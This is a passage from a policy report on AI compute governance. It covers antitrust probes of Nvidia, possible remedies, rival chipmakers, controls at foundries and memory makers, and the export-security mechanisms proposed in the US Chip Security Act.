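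The senators asked Nvidia why it had not bought Groq outright, which staff it had hired, and whether others could still license Groq's designs. They also cited a federal rule that requires officials to disregard any arrangement made to avoid merger notification and judge the substance of the deal.

The Justice Department opened an inquiry into Nvidia's Groq deal shortly after it was announced and sent Nvidia a formal request for information, the *New York Times* reported in September 2026. An Nvidia spokesperson replied that the Groq story was "a prime example of the American system working as designed". The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* points out that this reply defends the result without explaining why Nvidia chose that structure.

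Nvidia's legal position is fairly strong, because Groq still exists, can license its designs and is raising $650 million to rebuild. To win, the government would have to show that the deal worked as a merger even though control of Groq never changed hands. It could strengthen its case by pointing to similar deals. In September 2025, Nvidia licensed technology from Enfabrica, which makes equipment for connecting AI chips, and it later paid the AI company Poolside $6 billion for a licence and hired 109 of its staff.

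Even if the government won, little might change. The Next Web considers fines possible but thinks the government is unlikely to undo the deal. The US penalty for failing to report a merger is a little over $50,000 a day, or about $19 million for a year. Nvidia paid roughly a thousand times that for the deal. Requiring companies to report such deals in advance, while the engineers still work for the smaller company, would be a better way to discourage them.

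European merger rules may have the same gap. The EU has developed ways to review purchases of promising companies that are too small to meet the usual thresholds, but The Next Web doubts that a licence followed by hiring would qualify for such a review. Nvidia is also in talks with Rebellions, a South Korean inference chipmaker that The Next Web describes as outside US merger review.

Nobody knows whether Groq would have become a serious competitor on its own. The deal may even have suited an official interested in coverage, because Groq's technology now goes into chips with Nvidia's firmware. But Groq made so few chips that the gain in coverage was tiny, and customers lost an independent alternative in inference, where Nvidia faces more competition than in training.

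### Where the investigations stand

The Justice Department's investigation of Nvidia began under President Biden and has continued under President Trump. It covers the company's deals, its stakes in other firms and the way it sells chips, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). In October 2026 officials were also looking into Nvidia's plan to buy Hugging Face, a website where developers share open AI models and data. They were asking whether Nvidia could use the site to harm rivals. Nvidia has promised to keep the site open and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

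*报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, by 鲍 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, adds from the same Reuters report that officials were asking whether Nvidia had offered larger chip allocations to customers who also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. If it did, it used the chip shortage to sell the other two products. Officials had also examined Nvidia's purchases of Run:ai, whose software helps AI chips run more efficiently, and SchedMD, whose software schedules work on supercomputers.

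In November, the news site *Semafor* identified three Justice Department proceedings that could involve Nvidia, including an antitrust investigation (Seyfferth, 2026). An investigation is not evidence of wrongdoing, and many end without a lawsuit.

France may reach a decision sooner. Its competition authority raided Nvidia's local offices in September 2023 during an inquiry into cloud computing, and later opened a separate case on the company. In a 2024 study, it warned of the AI industry's dependence on CUDA. On 9 July 2026 Umberto Berkani, the authority's head of investigations, said the Nvidia investigation was nearing its end but gave no date for a ruling (Stanciuc, 2026, *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). The European Commission reviewed the Arm takeover but does not appear to have opened formal proceedings over how Nvidia sells its chips.

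China's case stems from Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, which China's market regulator approved in 2020 with conditions. In September 2025 the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the conditions and China's antimonopoly law. It did not explain how, and said it would investigate further.

### What each remedy would do to compute governance

An antitrust authority that wins a case or finds a problem with a merger can choose from several remedies, but few would directly create another company that designs AI chips.

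| Remedy | Number of independent AI chip designers |
|---|---|
| Block the purchase of a chip designer | Stays the same instead of falling by one |
| Block the purchase of a software company or website | No change |
| Sell chips and networking separately | No change |
| Make CUDA work with other chips | No immediate change, but small designers may grow |
| Sell chips to everyone on fair terms | No change |
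| License chip designs to rivals | May rise |
| Separate networking or investments from chip design | No change |
| Split the chip design business in two | Rises by one |

Blocking a deal preserves a supplier that would otherwise disappear. If that supplier is as small as Groq was, leaving it independent barely reduces the share of chips officials can oversee, though they might have another design to inspect. If it is growing fast, officials will eventually need its cooperation or a law that binds it. Stopping the Hugging Face purchase would not change the number of chip suppliers. It could affect who controls the distribution of open AI models, a separate problem from tracking chips.

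**Unbundling** would let customers buy Nvidia's chips without its networking equipment and without losing their place in the queue. A location check inside the chip would still work, but a limit on how many chips can work together might not, because a large training run depends on the network between the chips. If Nvidia supplies both the chips and the network, it can design such a limit into the whole system. If another company supplies the network, the limit would have to sit entirely in the chip, or the two companies would have to agree on a standard.

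An unbundling order could also help officials who want to know where chips go. To check that Nvidia was treating customers equally, a monitor would need records of who ordered chips, when they ordered and when the chips arrived. A chip registry would need much of the same information. But companies usually hand over such records on condition that the authority keeps them confidential, so sharing them with export-control officials might require a separate legal power.

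**Interoperability** remedies would make it easier to run CUDA programs on other companies' chips. An authority could strike out restrictive licence terms or order Nvidia to publish the technical details that its rivals need. AMD and other designers that already have chips to sell would probably benefit first.

The effect of interoperability on a governance feature's coverage would depend on whether the feature was voluntary. If interoperability moved ten percentage points of new compute from Nvidia to AMD, a feature found only in Nvidia's chips would lose ten points of coverage, but one that US law required of every American designer would lose none. Nvidia might also be less willing to offer a voluntary feature if customers could leave more easily.

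Such an order would need to tell rivals how CUDA programs behave without giving them Nvidia's secret signing keys or the right to replace the firmware on its chips, neither of which they need. If it gave them either, remote attestation could fail, because an inspector might receive a valid signature from altered firmware or find so many permitted versions that the list of approved fingerprints was of little use. Nvidia could call almost any inconvenient disclosure a security risk, so the authority would need engineers who could judge whether the risk was real.

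**Compulsory access** can mean a duty to sell chips or a duty to license technology. A duty to sell on fair terms would help cloud companies that suspect Nvidia of favouring its business partners. The number of chipmakers would stay the same, but more buyers could get chips, and officials would have to track them.

Antitrust enforcement could also clash with export controls, as Nvidia's experience in China shows. When the Chinese regulator approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, it required Nvidia to keep supplying GPUs and networking equipment to Chinese customers on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. After the US export controls of October 2022, Nvidia could no longer sell some of its best products there. The regulator thinks Nvidia broke the conditions but has not said whether this is the reason.

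Within one country, lawmakers can prevent an antitrust order to supply chips from conflicting with export law by letting the supplier refuse buyers when export law requires it. Cases where the supplier only suspects smuggling are harder. If the order forbids refusal without proof, chips may reach smugglers. If any suspicion is enough, Nvidia could use it as a pretext to turn away a customer that also buys from AMD. If an export-control office ruled quickly on suspicious purchases, it would make the decision instead of Nvidia.

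A duty to license chip designs could bring in new suppliers, but they would still need factory capacity and memory. Their designs might all start with the same security block, so inspectors could reuse much of their work, but the chips would also share any flaw in the block. Licensees could remove the block to make their chips cheaper or more attractive, unless another law required them to keep it.

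**Structural separation** means dividing a company. Belfield argues that this is easier with compute than with data or skilled people, because an authority can count data centres and split a cloud provider into two companies of similar size. Skilled people are harder to divide because they can resign. This makes Nvidia harder to split, since it owns no factories for its AI chips and depends heavily on its engineers, designs and software. An authority could assign half the engineers to a new company, but it could not stop them from going back. Groq lost much of its value to competitors when its engineers left.

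If Nvidia were successfully split into two competing chip companies, governance coverage would not fall at first. Both companies would start with the same chip designs and governance features and be subject to US law. After a generation or two of chips, however, their firmware would differ, inspectors would have to learn two designs, and either company might drop a voluntary governance feature to win customers from the other. Nvidia's sales records and export-compliance staff would also have to be transferred, and officials could lose track of chips in the process.

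A milder separation would make Nvidia give up its networking business or its stakes in AI companies. This would remove some of its reasons to favour particular customers while leaving one company in charge of the chips and their firmware. Officials who rely on Nvidia for governance features would find this much easier to accept, but it would do little to help customers who want a different chip.

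### Whether competition helps security

Some supporters of antitrust enforcement deny that they are trading security for lower prices. Gail Slater, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, has said that national champions are "too often national chokepoints". She uses "chokepoints" to mean weaknesses rather than points of control, since a country that relies on one company has few alternatives if that company fails or charges too much.

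Warren and Blumenthal make a similar argument about competition with China. They say China is promoting open standards and competition among its chipmakers, which may give it more innovative and resilient chips in the long run, while Nvidia's dominance holds back American firms. The letter offers little evidence for this prediction. China has also received far fewer advanced chips because of US export controls, so it is hard to tell how much its industrial policy has helped or harmed its chipmakers.

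The argument about resilience is stronger, but only for problems that begin at Nvidia. If someone found a serious flaw in Nvidia's chips, a second designer with different firmware could keep supplying customers. A second designer would not protect them from an earthquake or a war in Taiwan, because TSMC would probably make both companies' chips.

People who worry about security have reasons to be cautious about antitrust remedies. An order to open interfaces may expose weaknesses to attackers as well as competitors. A break-up may interrupt cooperation between a company and the agencies that oversee it, as the US Defense Department warned when the Justice Department sought to break up AT&T. Court orders can also last for years, while chip designs and smuggling methods change much faster.

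The security risks of antitrust action vary greatly by remedy. Requiring Nvidia to sell cables separately would hardly threaten an export-control system, but forcing it to accept other companies' firmware might. An engineer's account of what a particular order would break should therefore count for more than a general claim that antitrust action endangers security.

Security arguments can enter competition cases in several ways, including through laws that let ministers intervene in mergers. The British government ordered an in-depth review of the Arm takeover in November 2021 on competition and national security grounds. EU law also allows member states to act against a merger to protect public security, even if the European Commission has approved it.

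Cases about a dominant company's conduct usually have no separate stage for considering security concerns. Nvidia could raise them as a legitimate reason for its conduct, for example by arguing that it refused an order because it suspected smuggling. Security agencies could also advise on a remedy before an authority or court adopts it. Much of the agencies' technical information may come from Nvidia, so it would help if they gave this advice in writing and competitors' engineers could comment on the parts that were not secret.

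Governments can also decide not to bring a case. Asked by Reuters about Hugging Face, the Justice Department declined to comment on the inquiry but said it would "continue to prioritize advancement of Super Intelligence", the White House's term for AI. That could mean protecting Nvidia as a national champion or the companies that want to compete with it.

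## Which new chipmakers weaken control and which do not

Antitrust remedies rarely create new chip designers, but public money and demand for AI are creating them in several countries. How much a newcomer weakens control depends mainly on who manufactures its chips and which governments have authority over it. A British start-up gives officials one more company to deal with, but it still needs a foundry such as TSMC, which can turn it away. Huawei has its chips made in Chinese factories, where American and Taiwanese officials have no authority.

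### Four suppliers compared

AMD sells chips to outside customers, as Nvidia does. Google is the largest of the cloud companies that design their own chips. The table uses three British start-ups, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, to represent designers backed by American allies. They won £146.8 million in government contracts in December 2026, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026). Huawei leads China's chipmakers. The shares for AMD and Huawei come from the Voronoi chart of the five main designers' shipments.

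| | AMD | Google's TPU | British start-ups | Huawei's Ascend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent scale | About 5% of compute shipped in late 2025 | 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 | £146.8 million in public contracts | About 3% of compute shipped in late 2025 |
| Designer | AMD | Google, with Broadcom | Fractile, OLIX and Lumai | Huawei |
| Manufacturer | TSMC | TSMC | Foreign foundries, as Britain has none for the most advanced chips | Mainly SMIC, China's largest foundry |
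| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron | SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron | Depends on the design | Huawei's own, from a source it does not name |
| Government that can bind the designer | United States | United States | United Kingdom | China |
| Who would install a governance feature | AMD | Google and Broadcom | Each start-up | Huawei |

American export law also reaches some foreign designers. A chip made abroad can need a US licence if its makers used certain American software or tools, and advanced factories depend on both. The US government can therefore restrict exports of a British or South Korean AI chip to China. It would have much more difficulty requiring location verification in a British chip sold to a British university, and would probably have to ask the British government to impose the requirement.

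AMD's growth hardly affects control over who gets chips. Its processors come from the same foundry as Nvidia's, use memory from the same companies and fall under the same American export rules. Only governance features that Nvidia adopts voluntarily would cover fewer chips if customers moved to AMD.

AMD is also still far from rivaling Nvidia. Air Street Press, a publisher linked to an investment firm, counts citations of AI chips in open research papers in its *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026*. Citations of AMD's chips rose from 251 in 2025 to 472 in 2026, but Apple's had 998, probably because many researchers run small models on their own Macs. Air Street Press concludes that Nvidia's challengers are mostly not succeeding in open research. Commercial users may be switching faster than researchers because they often have engineers who can adapt their software.

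### Public money outside the United States

The British government worries that its chip companies will leave for the United States. In June 2026 it planned "strategic purchases" from them to build a £37 billion chip industry (Stan, 2026, *UK plans to buy AI chips from British firms*). Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* (2026) puts investment in the whole industry at £1.1 billion.

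The contracts for Fractile, OLIX and Lumai are part of an Advanced Market Commitment, a scheme under which the government commits to buying hardware early from AI chip start-ups. It had planned since 2025 to act as first customer for such start-ups. Early orders help because large customers are reluctant to rely on an unproven chip, and investors hesitate to fund one that has no customers. Fractile and Lumai will supply the AI Research Resource, a public computing service for British researchers.

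The government has also invested in two of the companies. Its Sovereign AI venture fund joined a funding round for OLIX, announced in August and worth at least £100 million. In November the fund invested in Fractile alongside the state-owned British Business Bank, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). As both investor and customer, the government has far more influence over what these companies build than over what Nvidia builds.

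None of this affects global coverage yet. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB200 chips cost between $33,000 and $42,000 each, so £146.8 million would buy roughly five thousand of them. Nvidia had shipped about three million chips of that generation outside China by October 2025.

The European Union has put most of its effort into factories. Its 2023 Chips Act was meant to help double Europe's share of world chip production to 20% by 2030. Governments and companies have committed more than €52 billion to production facilities under the law, according to *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), the European Commission's proposal to replace it. Europe's share is still below 10%, and Science|Business reports that the EU is highly unlikely to reach its target. An official quoted there says Europe has kept its share while the world market doubled.

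In November 2026 the EU announced €525 million for chip design start-ups, about a hundredth of the sum committed to factories. Euronews' *EU bets €525 million on home-grown chip designers* (2026) notes that European companies earn less than 1% of the world's chip design revenue.

The Commission proposed Chips Act 2.0 on 3 June 2026. According to European Parliament Research's *Chips act 2.0* (2026), the new law would correct the first one's heavy focus on building large factories and do more to create demand, partly by having public bodies buy new European chips early. Its highest priority would still be one factory, which would make AI chips and other advanced semiconductors and could begin pilot production between 2030 and 2033.

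The proposal is not yet law. Ministers debated it on 24 September 2026, at a meeting where they also discussed new merger guidelines (Council of the EU, *Competitiveness Council*, 2026). In the European Parliament, it has gone to the industry committee (European Parliament Research, *Review of the European Chips Act (Chips Act 2.0)*, 2026). The European Committee of the Regions, the EU's advisory assembly of regional and local politicians, adopted an opinion on 2 December that asked for faster procedures and less paperwork (European Committee of the Regions, *Chips Act 2.0*).

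The Commission's reasons for wanting European chips could conflict with compute governance. It warns that regions without their own chip industry risk becoming "dependent on components that others may restrict or condition". An American law requiring location verification in exported chips would be such a condition. European officials who don't object to the check might still want an alternative supplier in case they dislike the next condition.

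Several Asian governments also fund chipmaking. Aguirre describes a South Korean strategy for $280 billion of investment by 2030, supported by research funding, subsidies and tax breaks. Japan has put public money into Rapidus, which was founded in 2022 with backing from eight large Japanese firms and aims to make 2-nanometre chips by 2027. India launched a chip subsidy programme of about $10 billion in 2021, but its largest factory project is for older types of chip that are unsuitable for AI data centres.

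Rapidus could weaken control more than a new chip designer would, because it is a foundry. If TSMC refuses to work with a designer today, the designer has few alternatives. Rapidus and the planned European factory would add two, and a government that wanted to keep a designer out of the market would then need cooperation from Japan and the EU as well as Taiwan. They might well cooperate, since Japan and the Netherlands already restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

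South Korea can already make an AI chip without TSMC. Samsung manufactured the Rebel-Quad processor for Rebellions, a South Korean start-up, and also supplied the chip's high-bandwidth memory. Officials who wanted to stop production of such a chip would have to persuade Samsung or the South Korean government.

### Chips that never go on sale

When cloud companies use their own chips, officials may not know how many there are. When Nvidia sells chips to Microsoft, both companies record the sale, so an inspector can compare their records. When Google installs TPUs in its own data centres, no customer has records to compare with Google's. Aguirre observed in 2024 that information was harder to get about TPUs than about Nvidia's GPUs, and suggested that regulators learn from tax research, which finds that vertically integrated firms, which own several stages of production, are better able to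 avoid tax.

Value-added tax shows how this works. Suppose a shop buys a chair from a furniture maker for £100 plus £20 of tax. The shop can claim the £20 back, so it keeps the invoice and reports the purchase. If the furniture maker leaves the sale out of its tax return, the tax office can spot the mismatch. But if the furniture maker owns the shop, the chair moves within one company and no independent business reports it.

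Aguirre cites an experiment with more than 400,000 firms in Chile, published by the economist Dina Pomeranz in 2015. When firms were told they would be monitored more closely, they changed their reporting less for sales that already left a paper trail, which suggests that the paper trail was already deterring misreporting. The experiment tested tax reporting, not chip reporting. Google also has little reason to hide TPUs from regulators now, but it would have one if a law taxed compute or limited how much a company could own.

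Google does not disclose how many TPUs it buys, so Epoch AI works it out indirectly. It estimates Google's spending from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies the chips, and estimates the price from what a TPU costs to produce:

price per chip = production cost ÷ (1 − Broadcom's profit margin)

number of chips = Google's spending ÷ price per chip

Small errors in these inputs can change the answer a lot. Suppose Google spends $10 billion on chips that cost $4,000 each to produce. If Broadcom's margin is 50%, the price is $8,000 and Google gets 1.25 million chips. If the margin is 60%, the price is $10,000 and Google gets 1 million.

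Epoch AI can check its Nvidia estimates against the company's announced figures. It estimated 4.3 million Hopper chips, compared with Nvidia's figure of 4 million, and 2.54 million of the newer Blackwell chips, compared with 3 million. Its Trainium2 estimate needed a large correction even though Amazon has disclosed some figures. An official enforcing a limit on compute would need better numbers than these.

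Better numbers on TPUs exist because Google buys the chips from Broadcom, which orders them from TSMC. An authority with the legal power to see Broadcom's and TSMC's records could count new TPUs about as accurately as Nvidia's chips. Broadcom also works on many other custom chips. The Machine Behind AI, an unsigned website, puts Broadcom's share of the market for helping companies design custom AI chips at about 70% and Marvell's at about 25%. If those figures are roughly right, these two American companies could tell officials about most of the chips that cloud companies design for themselves.

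Neither Broadcom nor TSMC would know what Google did with the chips after delivery. Google could move TPUs between data centres or use them for a large training run without any outside company recording it. AI developers rarely disclose this information themselves. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* points out that a database of notable AI models lists the training hardware for only 38% of the closed models, which are those not released for download. Some developers also train a single model on more than one type of chip. Amazon trained Nova Pro on both Trainium and Nvidia hardware, so an inspector with access only to Nvidia's records would have missed part of the training.

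Research papers are no better a guide. Air Street Press found that citations of TPUs fell by 7% in 2026, even though Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled in a single quarter that year.

On the other hand, chips that stay with their designer are harder to smuggle. A TPU in Google's own data centre has not passed through a distributor or reseller who could divert it, and one company is responsible for guarding it. Aguirre adds that integrated companies may find it easier to follow strict rules on privacy and cybersecurity. An official mainly worried about smuggling might therefore prefer that Google make its own chips, while one who wants to know what Google is training would prefer that it buy them from another company.

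Google's decision to sell TPUs to other companies strengthens control in one way and weakens it in another. Each sale creates a second set of records, but the buyer could resell the chips.

### China's own supply

Chinese chipmakers weaken control the most, because governments outside China can restrict these companies' purchases but cannot tell them what to build. Huawei and Cambricon, both Chinese designers of AI chips, are set to dominate China's AI server market, according to *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026). Analysts cited in *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (Tom's Hardware) expect Chinese designs to push Nvidia and AMD almost entirely out of China.

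Huawei also wants to make switching easier. Its goal is for Ascend chips to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026). If it succeeds, developers in China and any other country Huawei can supply will have less need for Nvidia's CUDA software.

Memory may be the hardest part to replace. Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was making high-bandwidth memory in volume by late November 2026. Yet Huawei is shipping its own without naming the source. If this memory contains stockpiled or smuggled foreign parts, stricter export controls could eventually limit how many Ascend chips Huawei makes. If a Chinese factory has started to produce it, the controls will matter less as that factory grows.

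Western competition policy has had little effect on Huawei's rise. US export controls gave Chinese customers a strong reason to buy Chinese chips, and the Chinese government has spent heavily on the industry. Aguirre lists a state fund that began in 2014 with $21 billion and, as of 2024, plans for a further $143 billion. Neither breaking up Nvidia nor protecting it from competitors would change how much memory or factory capacity Huawei has.

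Foreign governance features apply to less of the Chinese market as Nvidia's share there shrinks. Huawei could also weaken them elsewhere if it exported many chips, because a data-centre owner who objected to location verification could buy Huawei's Ascend chips instead. Huawei cannot yet export on that scale, because it ships little compute by world standards and has many customers at home.

### Moving control to the foundry and the memory makers

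More competition in chip design would leave manufacturing and lithography as concentrated as Sastry and colleagues found them. Officials who do not want to negotiate with every new designer could therefore turn to the companies that supply all the designers.

TSMC can refuse to make a chip and knows how many it has made, but to use that control well, a foundry has to know who its customer really is. In 2024, researchers took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip matching one that TSMC had made for a different Chinese company. TSMC stopped supplying that company. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department told foundries to presume that advanced processors were AI chips subject to export controls unless they met certain conditions, such as having a trusted designer. A rule like this puts the burden of proof on the designer and makes it harder for a company to get chips through another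 company's order.

Memory makers could provide a second count of a designer's processors. Suppose each processor needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and the designer reports 900,000 processors. If the memory makers delivered eight million stacks, that would be enough for 100,000 more processors than reported. Some of the extra stacks would be spares or faulty, but an inspector could ask about the rest. Because different companies make the processors and the memory, they would usually have to cooperate to falsify both counts.

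The EU's planned reporting system would not help much with this. Under Chips Act 2.0, companies could share supply-chain information on a common platform, but only in aggregated form and without commercially sensitive details. Officials could learn of a shortage from this information, but not how many AI chips a particular designer had ordered.

The foundry, TSMC, and the memory makers lose track of the chips early. TSMC delivers the finished chips to the designer or a server manufacturer, and neither TSMC nor the memory makers normally deal with the data centre that receives them.

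| Task | Foundry | Memory maker | Chip designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off a banned designer | Yes | Yes, if the chip needs its memory | Not applicable |
| Count new chips | Yes | Approximately | Only its own |
| Refuse a banned buyer | Only if it learns who the buyer is | Rarely | Yes, for the first sale |
| Insist on a security circuit | Yes | No | Yes |
| Write and update the firmware | No | No | Yes |
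| Find out where a chip is years later | No | No | Only with a governance feature |

A government could go further and forbid TSMC from making any AI chip without a particular security circuit. TSMC receives the layout of every chip before production, so it could check for the circuit. It could also write a unique secret key into each chip during testing. But the circuit would do nothing useful unless the rest of the chip was designed to work with it and the firmware switched it on. The designer writes the firmware and can change it after the chip leaves the factory. To check that a location feature worked, somebody would have to test finished chips running the designer's current firmware, and test them again after important updates.

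Officials can move decisions about who may obtain new chips to the foundry, TSMC, whether there are five designers or fifty. But for location verification or remote attestation, they would still need each designer's cooperation or a law that bound all of them. Officials could punish a designer that removed such a feature by having TSMC stop making its chips, but that would not restore the feature in chips already sold.

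Some designs also avoid one or both of these suppliers. Groq's first chip stored data in memory built into the processor, so it needed no high-bandwidth memory. The American foundry GlobalFoundries made it with older technology. Cerebras, an American start-up, also builds memory into its very large processors but relies on TSMC to make them. Controls on high-bandwidth memory would miss both companies. If more designers of inference chips take this approach, it will be harder to count chips through memory makers, and Huawei may find it easier to do without foreign memory.

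Relying on TSMC would bring back some of the problems of relying on Nvidia. TSMC could bargain hard over any new duty, and a mistake in its list of approved customers could put a small designer out of business. Taiwan's government would also have to enforce rules written largely in Washington, at the risk of Chinese retaliation. But TSMC has less reason than Nvidia to resist governance features, because it also makes chips for Nvidia's rivals and would keep most of the business if customers switched designers.

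Controls further up the supply chain, at ASML, would cover even more companies. Rapidus, Samsung, Intel and the planned European factory all need its extreme ultraviolet machines, or will need them, so ASML can influence who can build a factory that uses them. But a lithography machine lasts for many years and can print almost any design, so refusing to sell one is a crude way to control AI chips. ASML also has little control over a machine already in use unless it stops providing parts and maintenance.

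## Governance features as a condition of export or sale

Only a chip's designer can keep a location check working after the chip leaves the factory, and most designers have little commercial reason to do so. A government can give them a reason with a market-access condition, a rule that a chip may be exported or sold only if it has a given governance feature. The US Congress is close to passing a loose version of such a rule for exports, the Chip Security Act, which would apply to AMD and Google as well as Nvidia.

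### How a market-access condition works

Legislators can name the required feature in the law itself, but they usually set a goal and leave the technical standard to an agency, which can revise it as chips change. The agency can specify a design, such as a particular security circuit, or a result, such as being able to show which country a chip is in. A single design would be easier for inspectors to check, but a required result suits Nvidia's challengers better because each can meet it in its own way without copying Nvidia.

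The agency must also decide which chips to cover. Export controls already classify chips by performance and intended use, and a new rule can use these categories. A performance threshold gives designers a reason to sell chips just below it, as Nvidia did when it designed the H20 for China. Coverage also depends on whether the condition applies to exports or to sales. If Google ships its own TPUs from the United States to a data centre in Finland, it exports them but sells nothing, so only an export rule would cover them.

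A chip designer could show that it complies by sending sample chips to a laboratory or giving officials its firmware to examine. Location verification also requires continued checks for as long as the chips are worth smuggling, because a chip that passed the initial test could stop responding to location checks a month later.

A chip that stops responding to checks may have been smuggled, or it may be awaiting repair. If a rule covered a million chips and one in a thousand legally held chips failed its check each month, officials would face about a thousand false alarms a month. They would therefore have to give owners time to fix or explain the fault. If an owner had no good explanation, officials could inspect the site, refuse the owner any more chips or prosecute the exporter.

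### Offering export access as a reward

Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed rewarding chipmakers instead, in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In an advance export market commitment, the US Commerce Department would promise chipmakers future access to foreign markets if they built specified security features. The idea comes from advance market commitments, which governments have used for vaccines and Britain now uses for AI chips. An export commitment costs the public nothing, though, because foreign customers buy the chips.

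For example, the department could promise not to extend export controls to more countries, or promise to stop refusing licences by default for lower-risk customers in China. It would choose the features for each market based on who might attack the chips there. A chip for a trusted cloud company would need less protection than one for a buyer who might take it apart in a laboratory.

CNAS estimates that leading firms could build secure enough hardware in 18 months to four years. Many chips already have some of the parts, such as circuits that check whether anyone has altered the firmware. But manufacturers rarely design these to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip.

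The proposal would introduce governance features in stages. Chipmakers could begin with a firmware update that adds a simple operating licence to chips bound for places with a high risk of smuggling. The next generation of chips would show permanent marks if anyone tampered with them, which may be enough where inspectors can visit. Later chips would resist tampering well enough to make visits less necessary. The Commerce Department would open more markets to the chips as the features improved, and the government would pay outsiders to find flaws.

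A mandate binds every exporter, but a company can turn down a reward and keep selling wherever it is already allowed to. Its choice depends on how much it expects to earn and how likely it thinks the government is to keep its promise. Suppose the features cost $200 million to develop. A company that expects $2 billion of extra profit from the new markets should develop them if it thinks the government is more than 10% likely to keep its promise. A challenger that expects $100 million should not, even if it trusts the government completely. The commitment would therefore appeal most to Nvidia, which would put the features on more chips but let the dominant supplier into the new markets first.

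Companies also have reason to doubt that they would get the reward, because they might work for four years before collecting it, and American export policy seldom stays the same for that long. The Trump administration blocked sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from such sales. In December, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%.

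The Commerce Department began reviewing H200 applications case by case in January 2026. It required an independent American laboratory to test the chips before shipment, limited exports to China to half the volume sold to American customers, and made exporters check their buyers. These terms concerned money, quantities and customers rather than features in the chip, so a chipmaker could reasonably conclude that it might win access to China without building any new security features. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s.

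### What the Chip Security Act would require

Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced the Chip Security Act in the House of Representatives in May 2025. In June 2026 his *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* proposed adding a revised text of the act to the annual defence bill.

The revised text would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to check reliably whether a chip has been illegally diverted to a "destination of concern". These destinations are countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, and any others the Secretary adds.

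The requirements cover chips in the existing export categories for advanced AI hardware, computers that contain them, and close equivalents. The chips must be designed or marketed for data centres, which excludes gaming cards. Ordinary central processors and chips that mainly route network traffic are also exempt. A foundry has no duties unless it also designed the chip, so TSMC would have none for the chips it makes for Nvidia or AMD.

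A chip security mechanism need not be a governance feature. The text accepts any of these:

- regular audits or inventories at the customer's site
- regular statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company that keeps secure control of them or from another organisation the Secretary considers reliable
- location checks that time a chip's replies to a trusted server
- any other method that shows with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

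The Secretary could require different mechanisms in different regions and from different companies. Google might only have to sign a statement about the chips in its overseas data centres, while a Malaysian cloud company with identical chips had to accept inspections or location checks. That makes sense for stopping smuggling, since Google is unlikely to sell its chips to a smuggler, but it would also give American cloud companies an advantage over foreign competitors that rent out AI chips.

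If the president signed this text at the end of December 2026, the deadlines would be as follows.

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| The Commerce Department recommends mechanisms to Congress | 210 days | July 2027 |
| It publishes draft rules | 270 days | September 2027 |
| It requires mechanisms for exported chips | 1 year | December 2027 |
| It completes a first study of stronger mechanisms | 2 years | December 2028 |
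| It may require stronger mechanisms | 2 years after the study | December 2030 |

If the world's AI compute kept doubling every seven months, it would more than triple before the basic requirement took effect. A chip already abroad by then would come under the rule only if somebody re-exported it or transferred it to a new user.

The study of stronger mechanisms would look at their cost, their effect on a chip's performance and any new weaknesses they might create. It would also estimate what an attacker would have to spend to defeat them on a large scale, which may be the most useful number. If a smuggler makes $10,000 on each chip, a location check that can be disabled for $500 per chip will stop very few shipments, while one that costs $20,000 per chip to disable would make smuggling unprofitable.

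The Commerce Department could keep a record of the location and user of every exported chip, and require anyone who designs, sells, ships or guards one to provide the information. For exports, this record would be close to the registry that Sastry and colleagues describe. The department could also make companies report any sign of tampering and any chip that fails its check, after a reasonable time for repairs. Violating the Act would count as violating export control law, which carries up to 20 years in prison for deliberate offences.

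In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office estimates that the extra work under the committee version of the bill would take ten full-time employees and cost $12 million up to 2031. Ten people could not investigate a thousand false alarms a month with much care, so companies would have to do most of the checking.

### How the text changed

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026 in a recorded vote of 42–0, according to the congressional record reproduced in The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The committee replaced the original text with a weaker one, and the June amendment weakened it again. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the first two versions. Rehman is a blogger with no legal training, but quotes the committee's text at length.

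| | As introduced, May 2025 | Committee, March 2026 | Amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for basic mechanisms | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year |
| What they must verify | Location | Illegal diversion, as far as practicable | Illegal diversion, as far as the Commerce Department recommends |
| Duty to report failed checks or tampering | Yes, within 180 days | Yes, within 1 year | Only if the department chooses |
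| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 2 years |
| Stronger mechanisms after the study | Compulsory | Optional | Optional |

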